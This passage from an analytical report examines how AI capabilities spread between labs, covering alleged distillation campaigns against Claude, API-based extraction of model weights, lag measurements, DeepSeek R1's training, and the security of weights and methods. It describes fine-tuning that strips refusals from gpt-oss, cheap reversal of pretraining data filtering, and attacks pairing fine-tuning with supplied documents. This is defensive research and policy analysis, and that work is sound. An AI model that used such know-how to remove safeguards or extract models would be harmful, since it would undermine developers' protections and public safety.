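In September Anthropic extended its accusations to seven Chinese laboratories. ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026), a brief summary of a news report, gives 151 million exchanges for a single operation attributed to Alibaba, which may overlap with the June count. Anthropic also alleged that some companies had secretly passed their own customers' requests to Claude, and that some had bought transcripts of other people's conversations. A developer can close a fraudulent account but has little control over what an honest customer does with saved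 answers. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that one case of illicit distillation involved a model from Anthropic's most capable classes, Fable and Mythos.

All these counts come from Anthropic's own records, which outsiders cannot inspect. They measure how many answers the accounts collected, not how much any student model improved. Some of the requests may have come from engineers who just wanted help with their code. Anthropic also has an interest in the matter, as a competitor and as a supporter of controls on the export of advanced chips to China. It argued that the campaigns strengthened the case for those controls, because distillation on this scale also needs advanced chips (Liu, 2026, *Are China's 'AI tigers' cheating?*).

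The accused companies have said little. TechInformed reported in February that none of the three laboratories had replied to the allegations. Alibaba had not answered a request for comment when the Chinese state newspaper *Global Times* covered the June letter in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026). The article quoted Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, who said that distillation is common throughout the industry and called the accusations an attempt to "kick away the ladder". His first point is fair. Anthropic itself calls distillation a legitimate technique, but objects to the use of false accounts and of a competitor's model without permission.

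The Chinese government has rejected the claims. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) reports that the government threatened "countermeasures" if the United States used them as a pretext to hold back Chinese AI. The same article mentions a report that the American start-up Thinking Machines used several models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, to produce early training data for its own model. Critics point out that American developers trained their models on books and articles without asking the writers. None of this answers the allegation about fraudulent accounts, but it makes it harder for the accusers to say they follow the principle they are defending.

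*Anthropic's Alibaba fight raises a trillion-dollar question for IPO* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that Anthropic was asking the American government for help by late June. On 8 September the National Security Agency and other agencies accused six Chinese companies, in an advisory, of extracting capabilities from American models. The accusation no longer comes only from competitors, though the agencies may have relied partly on those competitors' evidence. *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (EconoTimes, 2026) cautions that neither the advisory nor Anthropic's figures measure how much distillation has contributed to Chinese AI as a whole.

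### Recovering part of a model through its interface

Distillation trains a new model to imitate an existing model's outputs, without copying its weights. In model extraction, an attacker uses a model's answers to work out some of its actual weights. RAND listed both among 38 routes of attack in May 2024, but the experts it consulted were very unsure how feasible the AI-specific attacks were.

Two months earlier, Carlini and colleagues (2024) had shown in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* that partial extraction was possible. They recovered the final layer of two small OpenAI models through the public API for less than $20. They also learned how many values a larger model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, uses to represent each token internally (its width), and estimated that recovering its final layer would cost under $2,000. They had warned the affected companies before publishing, and OpenAI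 and Google changed their APIs to make the attack harder.

Nobody could run a model with only its final layer, so the attack did not spread any capability. A competitor would probably have found the model's width more useful, because it gives a clue to the size of a model whose design OpenAI had kept secret. Although Carlini's team recovered real weights, giving their results to a rival would have been closer to leaking a small piece of the method.

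## Working out which route let followers catch up

Outsiders can see when a follower's model matches a leader's, but they can rarely tell how the follower caught up. In July 2026 the Chinese developer Moonshot released Kimi K3, which rivalled Anthropic's Fable and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 on important tests, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026). The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that Michael Kratsios, the American government's science adviser, accused Moonshot of training K3 on Fable's outputs and of having access to advanced Nvidia chips subject to export controls. Distillation or extra compute could explain much of K3's performance, but so could published papers, leaked methods or Moonshot's own research, and a developer that blames the wrong cause will spend its security budget on the wrong defences.

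### The trace each route would leave

| Route | What outsiders might see | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Published methods | Several developers improve soon after the same paper | They were already working on the idea |
| Leaked methods | One developer improves soon after a breach or a hire, with few experiments | The recruit's general skill |
| Independent discovery | A different design, with earlier papers or failed attempts behind it | A copied method that the follower has altered |
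| Distillation | The teacher's phrases and mistakes, and weakness where the teacher refuses to answer | AI-written text on the public web |
| Stolen weights | Almost identical answers, and abilities that the original's safeguards hide from customers | An authorised copy under another name |
| More compute | A larger model that improves about as much as its extra compute predicts | Better data or methods, if the compute is only a guess |

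Kimi K3 is much worse than the leading American models at turning known browser flaws into working attacks, and this weakness may be a trace of distillation. The British AI Security Institute (AISI) and the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) gave it 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome and scored how far it got towards a working attack (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). K3 scored 32%, while the leading American models averaged 76%. K3 never gained full control of the target, while those models did so in about 20 of the 41 tasks.

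The Decoder suggests that Moonshot may have trained K3 mostly on Claude's answers about general knowledge and programming. Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so those answers would include few examples of attacks. The two institutes did not draw this conclusion, and Moonshot may have put less effort into hacking than into the skills that popular tests measure. The result is better evidence against stolen weights than for training on Claude's answers, because a copy of Fable running without Anthropic's filters would probably have done much better.

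### How researchers measure a lag

*Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by the blogger scaling01, distinguishes two kinds of gap. A backward-looking gap is the time since the leaders first had the ability the follower has now. A forward-looking gap is the time the follower will need to match today's leader, which depends on how much compute and talent the follower can get. Published lags are usually backward-looking, so a four-month lag does not mean the follower will match today's leader in four months.

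Epoch AI combines results from many tests into one index. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, its researchers took the best open-weight model available and found the last date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better. The gap between the two dates averaged four months. An earlier Epoch AI analysis found a gap of three months.

For example, Moonshot released Kimi K2.6 on 20 April 2026 with a score of 151.6. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, a closed model released on 18 November 2025, scored 153.5, so by these scores the leaders had passed K2.6's level at least five months before its release. But both scores are uncertain by several points. Epoch recalculated them many times from random samples of the test results, and treated an open model as level with a closed one if it came out ahead at least 5% of the time. Under a stricter rule that required the open model's best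 estimate to be higher, the average lag would have been six months.

Even six months may understate the gap. Epoch AI notes that open-weight developers seem to tune their models more aggressively to public tests, and that leading companies do not always release their best models. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compared public tests with private ones and found that the public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. But the private tests may overstate it, because their owners often ran the open models through outside hosting companies, whose versions can perform worse.

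The gap also looks larger in points than in months. It averaged eight points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart.

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, is more relevant to dangerous capabilities than a general index. AISI tested two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, on 70 short hacking tasks, giving them five attempts at each. GLM-5.2 matched the best closed models from four months earlier, and V4-Pro matched one from five months earlier. AISI also tested them on a simulated company network with about 20 computers, where a complete attack requires 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. On this test, GLM-5.2 got as far as a model released almost seven months earlier.

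AISI summarises these results as a lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025. But on the simulated network, V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not the best model at hacking even when it was released. V4-Pro therefore lagged by more than seven months on long attacks. The network also had no active defenders, and AISI warns that the results do not measure other capabilities, such as biology.

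A model can be further behind in a dangerous field than it is in general. Axios reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had said in May that China was six to 12 months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities. It presented K3, released ten weeks after his statement, as a sign of how fast a lead can shrink. But K3's strong results were on general tests. On the simulated network, it completed 17 steps on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models and 11 for GLM-5.2, though it finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts.

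Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a later listing, gives a lag in cyber capabilities of six to seven months in October 2026. Another later measurement, *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026), uses a different general index and finds a shorter lag for GLM-5.2.

| Source | Models and ability | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | Best open-weight models, general | 3 months |
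| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Best open-weight models, general | 4 months (6 by the stricter test) |
| yaroslavvb, June 2026 | GLM-5.2, general | 3.4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Open-weight models, reasoning about furniture assembly | About 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3, hacking | 6 to 7 months |

These figures generally measure the time between a leader's release and a follower's. A leader may have used a method internally for months before releasing a model, so it can be further ahead in knowledge than in products.

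### How DeepSeek built V3 and R1

DeepSeek's R1 is an unusually good case for testing these explanations, because DeepSeek published both the model and an account of its training. OpenAI released o1-preview, its first reasoning model, on 12 September 2024. It said it had taught the model to reason with large-scale reinforcement learning, but did not publish the procedure. DeepSeek previewed its own reasoning model on 20 November and released R1 on 20 January 2025, just over four months after o1-preview.

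DeepSeek had developed two important methods before o1-preview appeared. In February 2024 it published group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that it later used to train R1 to reason. In May 2024 it described multi-head latent attention, a design that reduces the memory a model needs while running. It later used this design in V3, the base model for R1.

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) explains how GRPO works. For each question, the model writes a group of 16 answers, and a program rewards each one for having the right result and the required format. The algorithm then calculates how much better or worse each answer did than the rest of its group:

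advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose four of the 16 answers are right and get a reward of 1, and the other 12 get 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right answer has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. The algorithm adjusts the weights to make the right answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely. It needs only questions whose answers a program can check, with no human solutions or teacher model.

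DeepSeek first applied this procedure directly to V3's base model. The resulting model, R1-Zero, improved from 15.6% to 77.9% on an American mathematics competition over 10,400 training steps. It learned to write longer solutions, check its work and try other approaches. But its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. So to make R1, DeepSeek started with several thousand examples that were easier to read, then alternated reinforcement learning with training on selected answers.

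### What the $5.6 million left out

DeepSeek calculated the cost of V3 by multiplying about 2.8 million hours of chip time by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. The resulting $5.6 million leaves out earlier experiments, salaries and the cost of buying chips. It also leaves out the reasoning stage, which cost $294,000 according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*. That is about a twentieth of the base model's cost, so a company that already had a good base model could afford to act quickly on the idea behind o1.

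Copying a secret would mainly have saved DeepSeek money on experiments. The $5.6 million cost of its final runs does not include experiments, so the low figure is not evidence of copying. A record of how many experiments DeepSeek ran, and how many failed, would be much more useful to an investigator.

Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates that R1 took 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train and o1 about ten times as much, so DeepSeek cannot have caught up by using more compute. But the figure for o1 is speculative, since it rests on the assumption that OpenAI built o1 on GPT-4o and added little compute afterwards.

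### Whether DeepSeek distilled OpenAI's models

OpenAI's accusation rests mainly on its own records, which outsiders cannot check. Analysts have also looked for words and phrases that particular models overuse. Epoch AI notes that one reading of these patterns is that DeepSeek first trained on outputs from OpenAI's models and later switched to Google's Gemini, but it is unsure how much weight to give this. People have suggested on similar grounds that Anthropic trained its models on DeepSeek's data, and any developer that collects text from the web will pick up some that other models wrote.

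DeepSeek told the peer reviewers of its *Nature* paper that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models. It acknowledged that V3's training data came from the web and so included some AI-generated text. This is the company's own account, but two facts support it. OpenAI hid o1's raw reasoning from customers, so DeepSeek could not have collected the text most worth imitating. The procedure that produced R1-Zero also rewards correct results rather than similarity to another model's output.

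Quanta Magazine points out that a student model can still learn a lot from the answers customers do see. DeepSeek could have used such answers to improve V3 or polish R1's style. Most likely, DeepSeek learned from o1 that the idea was worth pursuing, then used an algorithm it already had. Distillation may have helped with other parts of the work. There is no public evidence that DeepSeek used a leaked method or stolen weights.

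DeepSeek also did not quite catch up. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* compares models on unusual programming tasks. It calls DeepSeek's R1 the first really capable open reasoning model but finds that R1 did not match o1-preview.

### What the "secret sauce" study adds

If methods spread almost instantly, by leak or rediscovery, developers with the same compute should get about the same results. Mertens and colleagues measured how far they differ. They took each model's score on MMLU-Pro, a test covering many academic subjects, and converted it to log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the score as a proportion after a correction for guessing. They then fitted this equation to the 809 models:

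log-odds = constant + b × log₁₀(C) + period + developer + remainder

C is training compute. The period term measures progress that all developers shared, the developer term measures an advantage common to one company's models, and the remainder is specific to each model. The estimate of b is 0.79, so ten times as much compute adds 0.79 to the log-odds.

Dividing a developer's term by b and raising 10 to the result converts the term into a compute multiplier. DeepSeek's term was 0.28, which gives 10^(0.28/0.79), or about 2.3. Its models therefore scored about as well as a small developer's would with 2.3 times the compute. The estimate is so uncertain that DeepSeek may have had no advantage. It also covers only ordinary models such as V3, not R1.

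Across all 809 models, compute explained 32% of the differences in performance, which developer built the model explained 14%, and shared progress explained about 7%. The other 47% was specific to individual models. These factors differ in relative importance in comparisons between the best early model and the best late one, or between the first model to reach a modest score and the smallest model that later reached it. The table gives each factor's contribution in log-odds, and the rounded figures do not add up exactly.

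| Factor | Best model: Llama 2 70B to GPT-4.5 | Modest score, less compute: Flan UL2 to Minitron 4B |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | +2.9 | −1.4 |
| Shared progress | +0.7 | +0.7 |
| Developer's technique | +0.3 | +0.8 |
| Specific to the model | −1.3 | 0.0 |
| Total change | +2.5 | +0.1 |

The extra compute accounts for more than all of the improvement in the best models. At the modest level, Minitron did slightly better than Flan UL2 with a fiftieth of the compute, and shared progress and the developer's own technique contributed about equally to this reduction. Shared progress made training 7.5 times as efficient between the first and last periods, or roughly 3.5-fold a year, which is close to the older estimate of threefold.

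The large differences between developers suggest that some methods spread slowly, and Mertens and colleagues conclude that they may spread more slowly than people often assume. But the developer term reflects the use of teacher models as well as secret methods. Microsoft, which had one of the largest advantages, trained its small Phi models partly on text that larger models had written. Nvidia made Minitron by cutting down a larger model and distilling from it, and published the technique. The equation does not count the teacher's compute in either case.

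A company's models can differ widely in efficiency even though it knows all its own methods. Within the major developers, models at the 90th percentile used compute 41 times as efficiently as those at the 10th. Some of this variation comes from models being built for different purposes, but a difference between two companies' models still need not mean that one has a secret the other lacks.

The data also have weaknesses. The sample includes 770 models from a leaderboard that were built on only 211 base models, so it contains less independent evidence than its size suggests. The figure for GPT-4.5's training compute, about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP, is an outside estimate, eight times Epoch AI's speculative figure for the later Grok 4. If that estimate is too high, the comparison overstates compute's role, although compute remained the main factor without such estimates. When Mertens and colleagues added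 ten reasoning models, compute mattered less but was still the main factor.

### What a short lag implies about compute

A lag combines the leader's advantage in compute with its advantage in methods. Suppose the leader trains with r times the follower's compute and has secret methods that make it s times as efficient. If the leader's effective compute grows G-fold a year, the follower's lag in years is:

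t = ln(r × s) / ln(G)

Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu combined. If r is 10 and G is 15 (the growth rate calculated earlier for the field), a follower should be about ten months behind even if the leader has no secrets (s = 1).

The measured lags are shorter. A four-month lag implies that r × s is only about 2.5, and a seven-month lag implies about 5. The followers must therefore be making up a factor of two to four in some other way. If the leader also has a secret worth a factor of three, the followers must be making up a factor of six to twelve. These numbers are rough, because estimates of the leaders' compute are partly guesswork and the tests may overstate the followers' capabilities.

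Epoch AI considers three ways a developer with little compute might close the gap, including inventing better methods and copying the leaders' methods. Inventing better methods is difficult because testing ideas takes compute, and the richest developers can also pay researchers more. Copying is limited because the leaders can copy the follower's methods in turn, especially if the follower publishes them, and a new training run takes perhaps three months, during which the leaders keep improving.

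The essay treats distillation as the most convincing of the three, because it helps followers much more than leaders. DeepSeek distilled R1 into smaller models using about 4 billion tokens. MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens from Claude, if Anthropic's count of exchanges is right and each was about 10,000 tokens long. The essay's guess is that distillation could narrow a tenfold compute gap severalfold but not close it. That would be enough to produce the measured lags without any leaked methods, if the leaders' secrets are worth little.

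### Fast leaks or easy rediscovery

A short lag between a leader and its followers can support opposite conclusions about the value of secrecy. Better internal security could lengthen the leader's advantage considerably if methods leak quickly, but it would achieve little if rivals soon find equivalent methods themselves.

The spread of reasoning models does not show which route let followers catch up. Epoch AI reports a rumour that Anthropic reproduced the approach within about two weeks of OpenAI's announcement. If the rumour is true, Anthropic might have learned the method from someone at OpenAI, or its researchers might already have been working on the idea.

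A clearer example of rediscovery comes from biology. DeepMind demonstrated AlphaFold 2 in late 2020 but gave only an outline of its design. Within seven months, a small academic team had built a similar system, RoseTTAFold, without knowing the exact architecture or training procedure. RoseTTAFold scored about 80% on an accuracy measure where AlphaFold 2 scored 90%, and it may have used about half as much compute. The outline and demonstration were enough for the team to recover most of the result, though the missing details may have accounted for some of the ten-point gap.

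Several observations could help to separate leaks from rediscovery.

| Observation | If leaks are the main cause | If rediscovery is the main cause |
|---|---|---|
| When followers begin | Sometimes before the leader's product is released | Mostly after the release, or independently of it |
| Who catches up | Mainly those with a source inside the leader | Any developer with enough compute and skill |
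| Methods that a product does not reveal | Spread about as fast as visible ones | Spread much more slowly |
| Followers' experiments | Few, with unusual settings right first time | Many, with failures |
| After the leader tightens internal security | The lag grows | The lag stays about the same |

The little evidence available favours rediscovery. News reports had described an OpenAI project on mathematical reasoning as early as November 2023, but rivals' reasoning models appeared only after o1-preview went on sale, several of them within months. This suggests that the product prompted them, though rivals may instead have known the method earlier and not thought it worth the money. Epoch AI reports that MiniMax and Zhipu still use much more compute for experiments than for final training runs. They would have less reason to do this if they had a leader's complete recipe, though they could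 still have obtained parts of one.

The most informative comparison would be between the speed at which rivals adopt methods that customers can notice and the speed at which they adopt hidden ones, such as a procedure for filtering training data. Only the leading developers can make this comparison properly, because they know when they discovered each of their methods, who had access and when they tightened security. They can then search rivals' papers and published code for the same techniques. If hidden methods turned up elsewhere as quickly as visible ones, particularly with the same arbitrary details, leaks would be the likely cause. A developer that found no trace of its hidden methods would learn less, because a rival that had stolen one would have good reason not to publish it.

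## What leaked methods add to models that anyone can download

A small group can combine the two routes by applying a leaked post-training or scaffolding technique to an open-weight model. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues single out these cheap techniques for this reason. The danger depends on how much the technique adds to what the developer has already done, and on whether the user can carry out the improved model's advice.

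### How much post-training can add

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, made an early attempt to measure such gains. They estimated how much extra training compute would have produced the same improvement:

compute-equivalent gain = C′ / C

where C is the compute used to train the original model, and C′ is the compute needed to train a model that gets the improved score without the technique. A gain of 5 means that the technique helped as much on that test as five times the training compute. The table gives some of their estimates.

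| Technique | Gain | One-time cost, as a share of training compute | Cost of running the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting the model to reason step by step | Over 9 on many tests | None | 10 times as much |
| Fine-tuning it to use a calculator, search engine and other tools | Over 20 on facts, mathematics and dates | 0.1% | Unchanged |
| Generating 100 answers and having a second model pick the best | Over 26 on a mathematics test | 0.05% | 200 times as much |
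| Scaffolding that divides a task among copies of the model | Over 10 on a programming test | None | About 80 times as much |
| Reinforcement learning from human feedback | Over 3,900 at following instructions, none on many other tests | 0.3% | Unchanged |

Most of the techniques had a gain above 5, and fine-tuning typically took less than 1% of the compute used in the original training. DeepSeek's R1 took an estimated 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, so fine-tuning it with 1% of that would use only 4% of the 10²⁴ FLOP available to the small group in the earlier example. On the tasks it helped with, a technique with a gain of 20 would make R1 as good as a model trained with 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is 80 times the group's compute.

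However, these gains are specific to particular tests, while extra training compute tends to improve a model more broadly. Davidson and colleagues took their figures from other researchers' papers and ran no experiments themselves. They had little confidence in any single estimate and did not know how much several techniques would add when combined. The figures are also out of date as a guide to what a leak would add today, because developers now train models to reason step by step and use tools before releasing them. Anyone who downloads a recent model already has much of the benefit, and a leaked technique adds only what the developer left out.

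### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

OpenAI has come close to testing what a leaked method adds to an open-weight model. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins et al., 2025) describes an attempt to make gpt-oss-120b as dangerous as possible before the company released it. The researchers assumed an attacker with skilled engineers, suitable data and a compute budget in the millions of dollars, but without the means to build a comparable model from scratch. They then trained the model as that attacker might, using OpenAI's most effective internal reinforcement learning techniques. In effect, they gave the attacker the company's private post-training methods along with the weights.

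The researchers first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly zero, and the model still did as well as before on general tests. They then trained one version for biology, with a web browser and specialised data, and another for hacking.

The biology version improved substantially on many tests. On the four that OpenAI ran itself, it beat o3, a closed OpenAI model, by one point on one and did worse on the other three. It was still worse than human experts at finding faults in laboratory protocols, even though the researchers had created training data for that specific skill. On four tests by SecureBio, a non-profit, it scored about the same as o3 on average and three to five points above an updated DeepSeek R1. Most of the improvement came from removing refusals and from the browser, neither of which requires a secret method.

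The researchers trained the hacking version on 264 practice challenges, but its gain on professional-level challenges was within the margin of error. Other training and scaffolding methods added no more than four percentage points. None of the models completed any of five simulated network attacks without hints. They failed mostly because they managed time badly, misused tools and abandoned promising approaches, which had little to do with security knowledge. Extra training on hacking did not fix these problems.

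Repeated attempts would help some attackers. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 tries at each professional-level challenge to solve 75% of them. An attacker searching published code for flaws could make that many attempts, but on a live system they would risk being noticed.

According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's own safety advisory group judged that these versions stayed below the threshold for high capability. OpenAI wanted to release the model, so it had an interest in that conclusion. The researchers acknowledged that they had used small training sets and simple scaffolding, and had not tried putting back the biology documents that OpenAI had filtered out.

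A leaked method might have made more difference to another company's model. OpenAI had already trained gpt-oss extensively with reinforcement learning, so further training of that kind had less to add. Wallace and colleagues did not apply their methods to DeepSeek's R1 or the other open-weight models they used for comparison, and acknowledged that they therefore underestimated the worst those models could do.

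*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* recommends this kind of worst-case testing as a necessary step before any open release. But a developer cannot try everything outsiders might do later, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) says it is unclear how to estimate worst-case behaviour rigorously.

### Removing dangerous knowledge before training

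If a model never learned the dangerous material, an attacker has to teach the model that material, which is harder than removing its refusals. Keeping the material out requires thorough filtering of the training data. OpenAI roughly halved the amount of text from several biology datasets in gpt-oss's training, yet the model did about as well on biology as o4-mini, a similar model without that reduction.

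In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested stricter filtering. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on ordinary text and some on text without documents related to biological threats. Their strictest filter removed every document containing at least two words from a list of suspicious terms, about 8% of the documents in the main stage of training. The models trained on filtered text did far worse than the others on questions about the removed subjects and about as well on everything else. The questions about the removed subjects were a harmless proxy for dangerous knowledge.

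The researchers then tried to teach the filtered models what they had missed by fine-tuning them on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text over 10,000 steps (a step is one adjustment of the weights). The models remained substantially resistant to this fine-tuning throughout, whereas safeguards added after training usually fail within a few hundred steps.

An attacker needs little computing to overcome this resistance. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate that an attacker with a suitable dataset could undo the filtering for less than $100. O'Brien and colleagues point out that anyone able to run 100 steps of fine-tuning could cheaply run thousands. They expect good data to be harder to get. The documents they used came from a research project that had spent over $200,000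 on its datasets and tests, and a collection of truly dangerous material might be much harder to assemble.

A strict filter therefore makes data on the filtered subject more useful to an attacker, and it also collects that data in one place. Someone trying to restore the missing knowledge would need documents like the ones the filter removed. O'Brien and colleagues chose not to publish the documents they removed. Security planners could easily overlook such a collection, because it is neither a set of weights nor, by RAND's definition, an algorithmic insight.

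An attacker may not need to retrain the model. When the researchers included a relevant scientific abstract with each question, the filtered models answered well. Another safeguard, which disrupts how a model processes harmful subjects, prevented this. But no combination of defences they tested withstood an attack that used both fine-tuning and supplied documents. The attacker still has to find the documents, and someone who can find them could also read them without the model.

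Two studies from 2026 show how much a model's abilities depend on its training data. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual words and phrases from the training data instead of whole documents. They used medicine as a stand-in for a dangerous subject because their models, with at most 1.8 billion parameters, were too small to have dangerous abilities. On medical text, the largest filtered model did only as well as an unfiltered one trained with about a seven-thousandth of the compute. Removing whole documents was equivalent to only a thirtyfold cut in compute. Filtering words and phrases was also ten times as resistant to fine-tuning as a leading method for making a trained model forget a subject.

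Maiwald and colleagues got a less encouraging result with models that predict the properties of proteins. They trained models of five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, and left viral proteins out of the data. This reduced performance on viral proteins, especially in larger models, and had almost no effect on performance on other proteins. Fine-tuning on the missing proteins then restored almost all of the lost performance, and the computing cost at most about $80 even for the largest model. The missing proteins were easy to obtain because they came from a public database. Filtering seems to be a stronger safeguard when the removed knowledge is scattered or expensive to collect than when anyone can download it.

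Even the more encouraging results apply only to the attacks the researchers tried. *DETER* (2026), a paper on suppressing capabilities during training, cites work in which stronger fine-tuning greatly reduced the durability that earlier studies had reported. All these models were also much smaller than the leading open-weight ones.

### What novices achieved in a laboratory

Tests of a model's knowledge do not show whether a person can use that knowledge. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience. Between June and August 2025, the participants had 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory. The researchers told them what to achieve but not how. One group could use the internet but no language models, and the other could also use the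 leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The developers' safety classifiers were off, so the models were a reasonable stand-in for open-weight models of similar ability.

The core sequence was growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a harmless laboratory virus. Four of the 77 people with language models completed it (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 with only the internet (6.6%). The difference is far too small to suggest that the models made people less likely to complete it.

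The models seemed to help with parts of the work. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the people with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the others, and they finished about six days sooner. More of them reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked. In an analysis that pooled all the tasks, models made success on a typical task an estimated 1.4 times as likely (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62). The researchers chose this analysis after seeing the results, so it is weaker evidence than the main comparison.

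The trial could easily have missed a real benefit. Hong and colleagues planned it expecting about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the other group to complete the sequence. They calculated that, because so few participants in either group succeeded, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting an effect if models doubled the odds of success. The result is therefore stronger evidence against a large improvement than against a moderate one.

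The participants' behaviour suggests why the models did not help more. Both groups rated YouTube as their most useful resource, probably because a video can show how to handle equipment or what healthy cells look like. In the DNA task, the models often suggested wrong sequences and materials, and a novice may not know enough to notice the errors. Forty per cent of the participants with access to models never uploaded a picture of their work. In the cell-growing task, those who used the models most did no better than the rest.

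Language models help novices much more with computer work than with laboratory work. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026), novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate on eight sets of computer tasks as novices with only the internet. The models often did better alone than when novices used them. So novices can lose some of a model's ability by using it badly on a computer, and more when they move to the laboratory.

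The trial is a poor guide to the worst that novices could do with current models. Hong and colleagues warn against using it that way, and say it does not cover added scaffolding or tools that automate laboratory work. It also left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, which would make a real project harder. But models have improved since mid-2025. The 2026 review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* cites evidence that leading models can now guide a user accurately through a complex virology procedure. Accurate guidance removes one of the obstacles the novices faced, but they would still lack practice.

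### Biology, hacking and AI research compared

In biology, a lack of hands-on skill probably limits novices more than a lack of access to model weights or secret methods does, but this doesn't apply to everyone.

A trained biologist already has the physical skill, can recognise a bad answer and may get much more from the same model than a novice would. Such a person is more likely to lack data that the developer filtered out, or a specialised model. Equipment may also replace some manual skill. *ABC-Bench* (2026), a set of biology tasks for AI agents, includes a trial in which an OpenAI model wrote and ran the instructions for a laboratory robot that assembled DNA. Scaffolding that connects an open-weight model to such equipment could therefore matter more than training the model further in biology. The evidence that physical skill was the main limit for novices is moderately strong for mid-2025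 models and weak for late-2026 models.

In hacking, the weights matter most, because a capable model can do the work itself without manual skill from the user. OpenAI's private training methods barely improved gpt-oss at hacking, where it failed mainly in general skills such as planning and persistence. Less than a year later, Kimi K3 completed a simulated network attack in one of ten attempts. The two tests were different, but they suggest that a better open-weight model helps an attacker more than secret training applied to an old one. Scaffolding is the most likely exception, because Wallace and colleagues tested only simple versions and cite other work in which dividing an attack among several agents improved results. Confidence in these conclusions should be moderate at best, because the direct evidence on leaked methods comes from one developer's study of one model.

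The evidence is thinnest for automated AI research, which Wallace and colleagues did not test. They judged in August 2025 that one model, gpt-oss, was not close to high capability in self-improvement and that further fine-tuning was unlikely to change this much. The main constraint is probably access to the weights of a model good enough to do research, followed by the compute to test its ideas. A leaked method could still save such a model from rediscovering what a leading developer already knows.

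## Deciding what to protect first and what to publish

Stolen weights are most useful to people who could never train a comparable model, while a leaked training method is most useful to people who nearly can. A developer's priorities therefore depend on which of these groups it fears more and how soon it expects harm. Specialists disagree about both, even when they accept most of the same facts.

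### The case for starting with the weights

In the interview by Rodriguez and Harris, Nevo explains why RAND began with weights instead of code or powerful algorithms. He thinks all of these need protection, as do the training data and the interface that customers use. But a thief who has the weights no longer needs the compute, data or methods that went into them. Training alone cost nearly $200 million for Gemini Ultra, a Google model from 2023.

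A stolen model soon goes out of date. Nevo partly accepts that this limits the damage where countries are competing for economic advantage, although a theft could still put the thief years ahead of where they would otherwise have been. He worries more about someone using a model "to do something terrible", which may still be possible with an outdated one. That risk is a strong reason to guard models with dangerous capabilities, but a weak reason to guard others. An attacker would gain little today from the weights of GPT-4, for example, because free models have overtaken it.

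Brundage adds that weights are the asset a company can most realistically defend, because the file is large and hardly anyone needs direct access to it. He compares weights with the private keys that secure online commerce, some of which would be worth billions of dollars to a thief. Their owners routinely keep these keys safe while people all over the world rely on them. A developer could likewise allow only approved kinds of data through a data centre's cables and require several people to agree before anyone moves the weights.

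Brundage also argues that methods are valuable only because people run them on chips, to make better weights or get more out of existing ones, and that governments can control chips. Chip controls are less reassuring if the thief is a state that already has plenty of chips, because it could use a stolen method to train its own model, however well the original developer guarded its weights.

### The case for protecting methods at once

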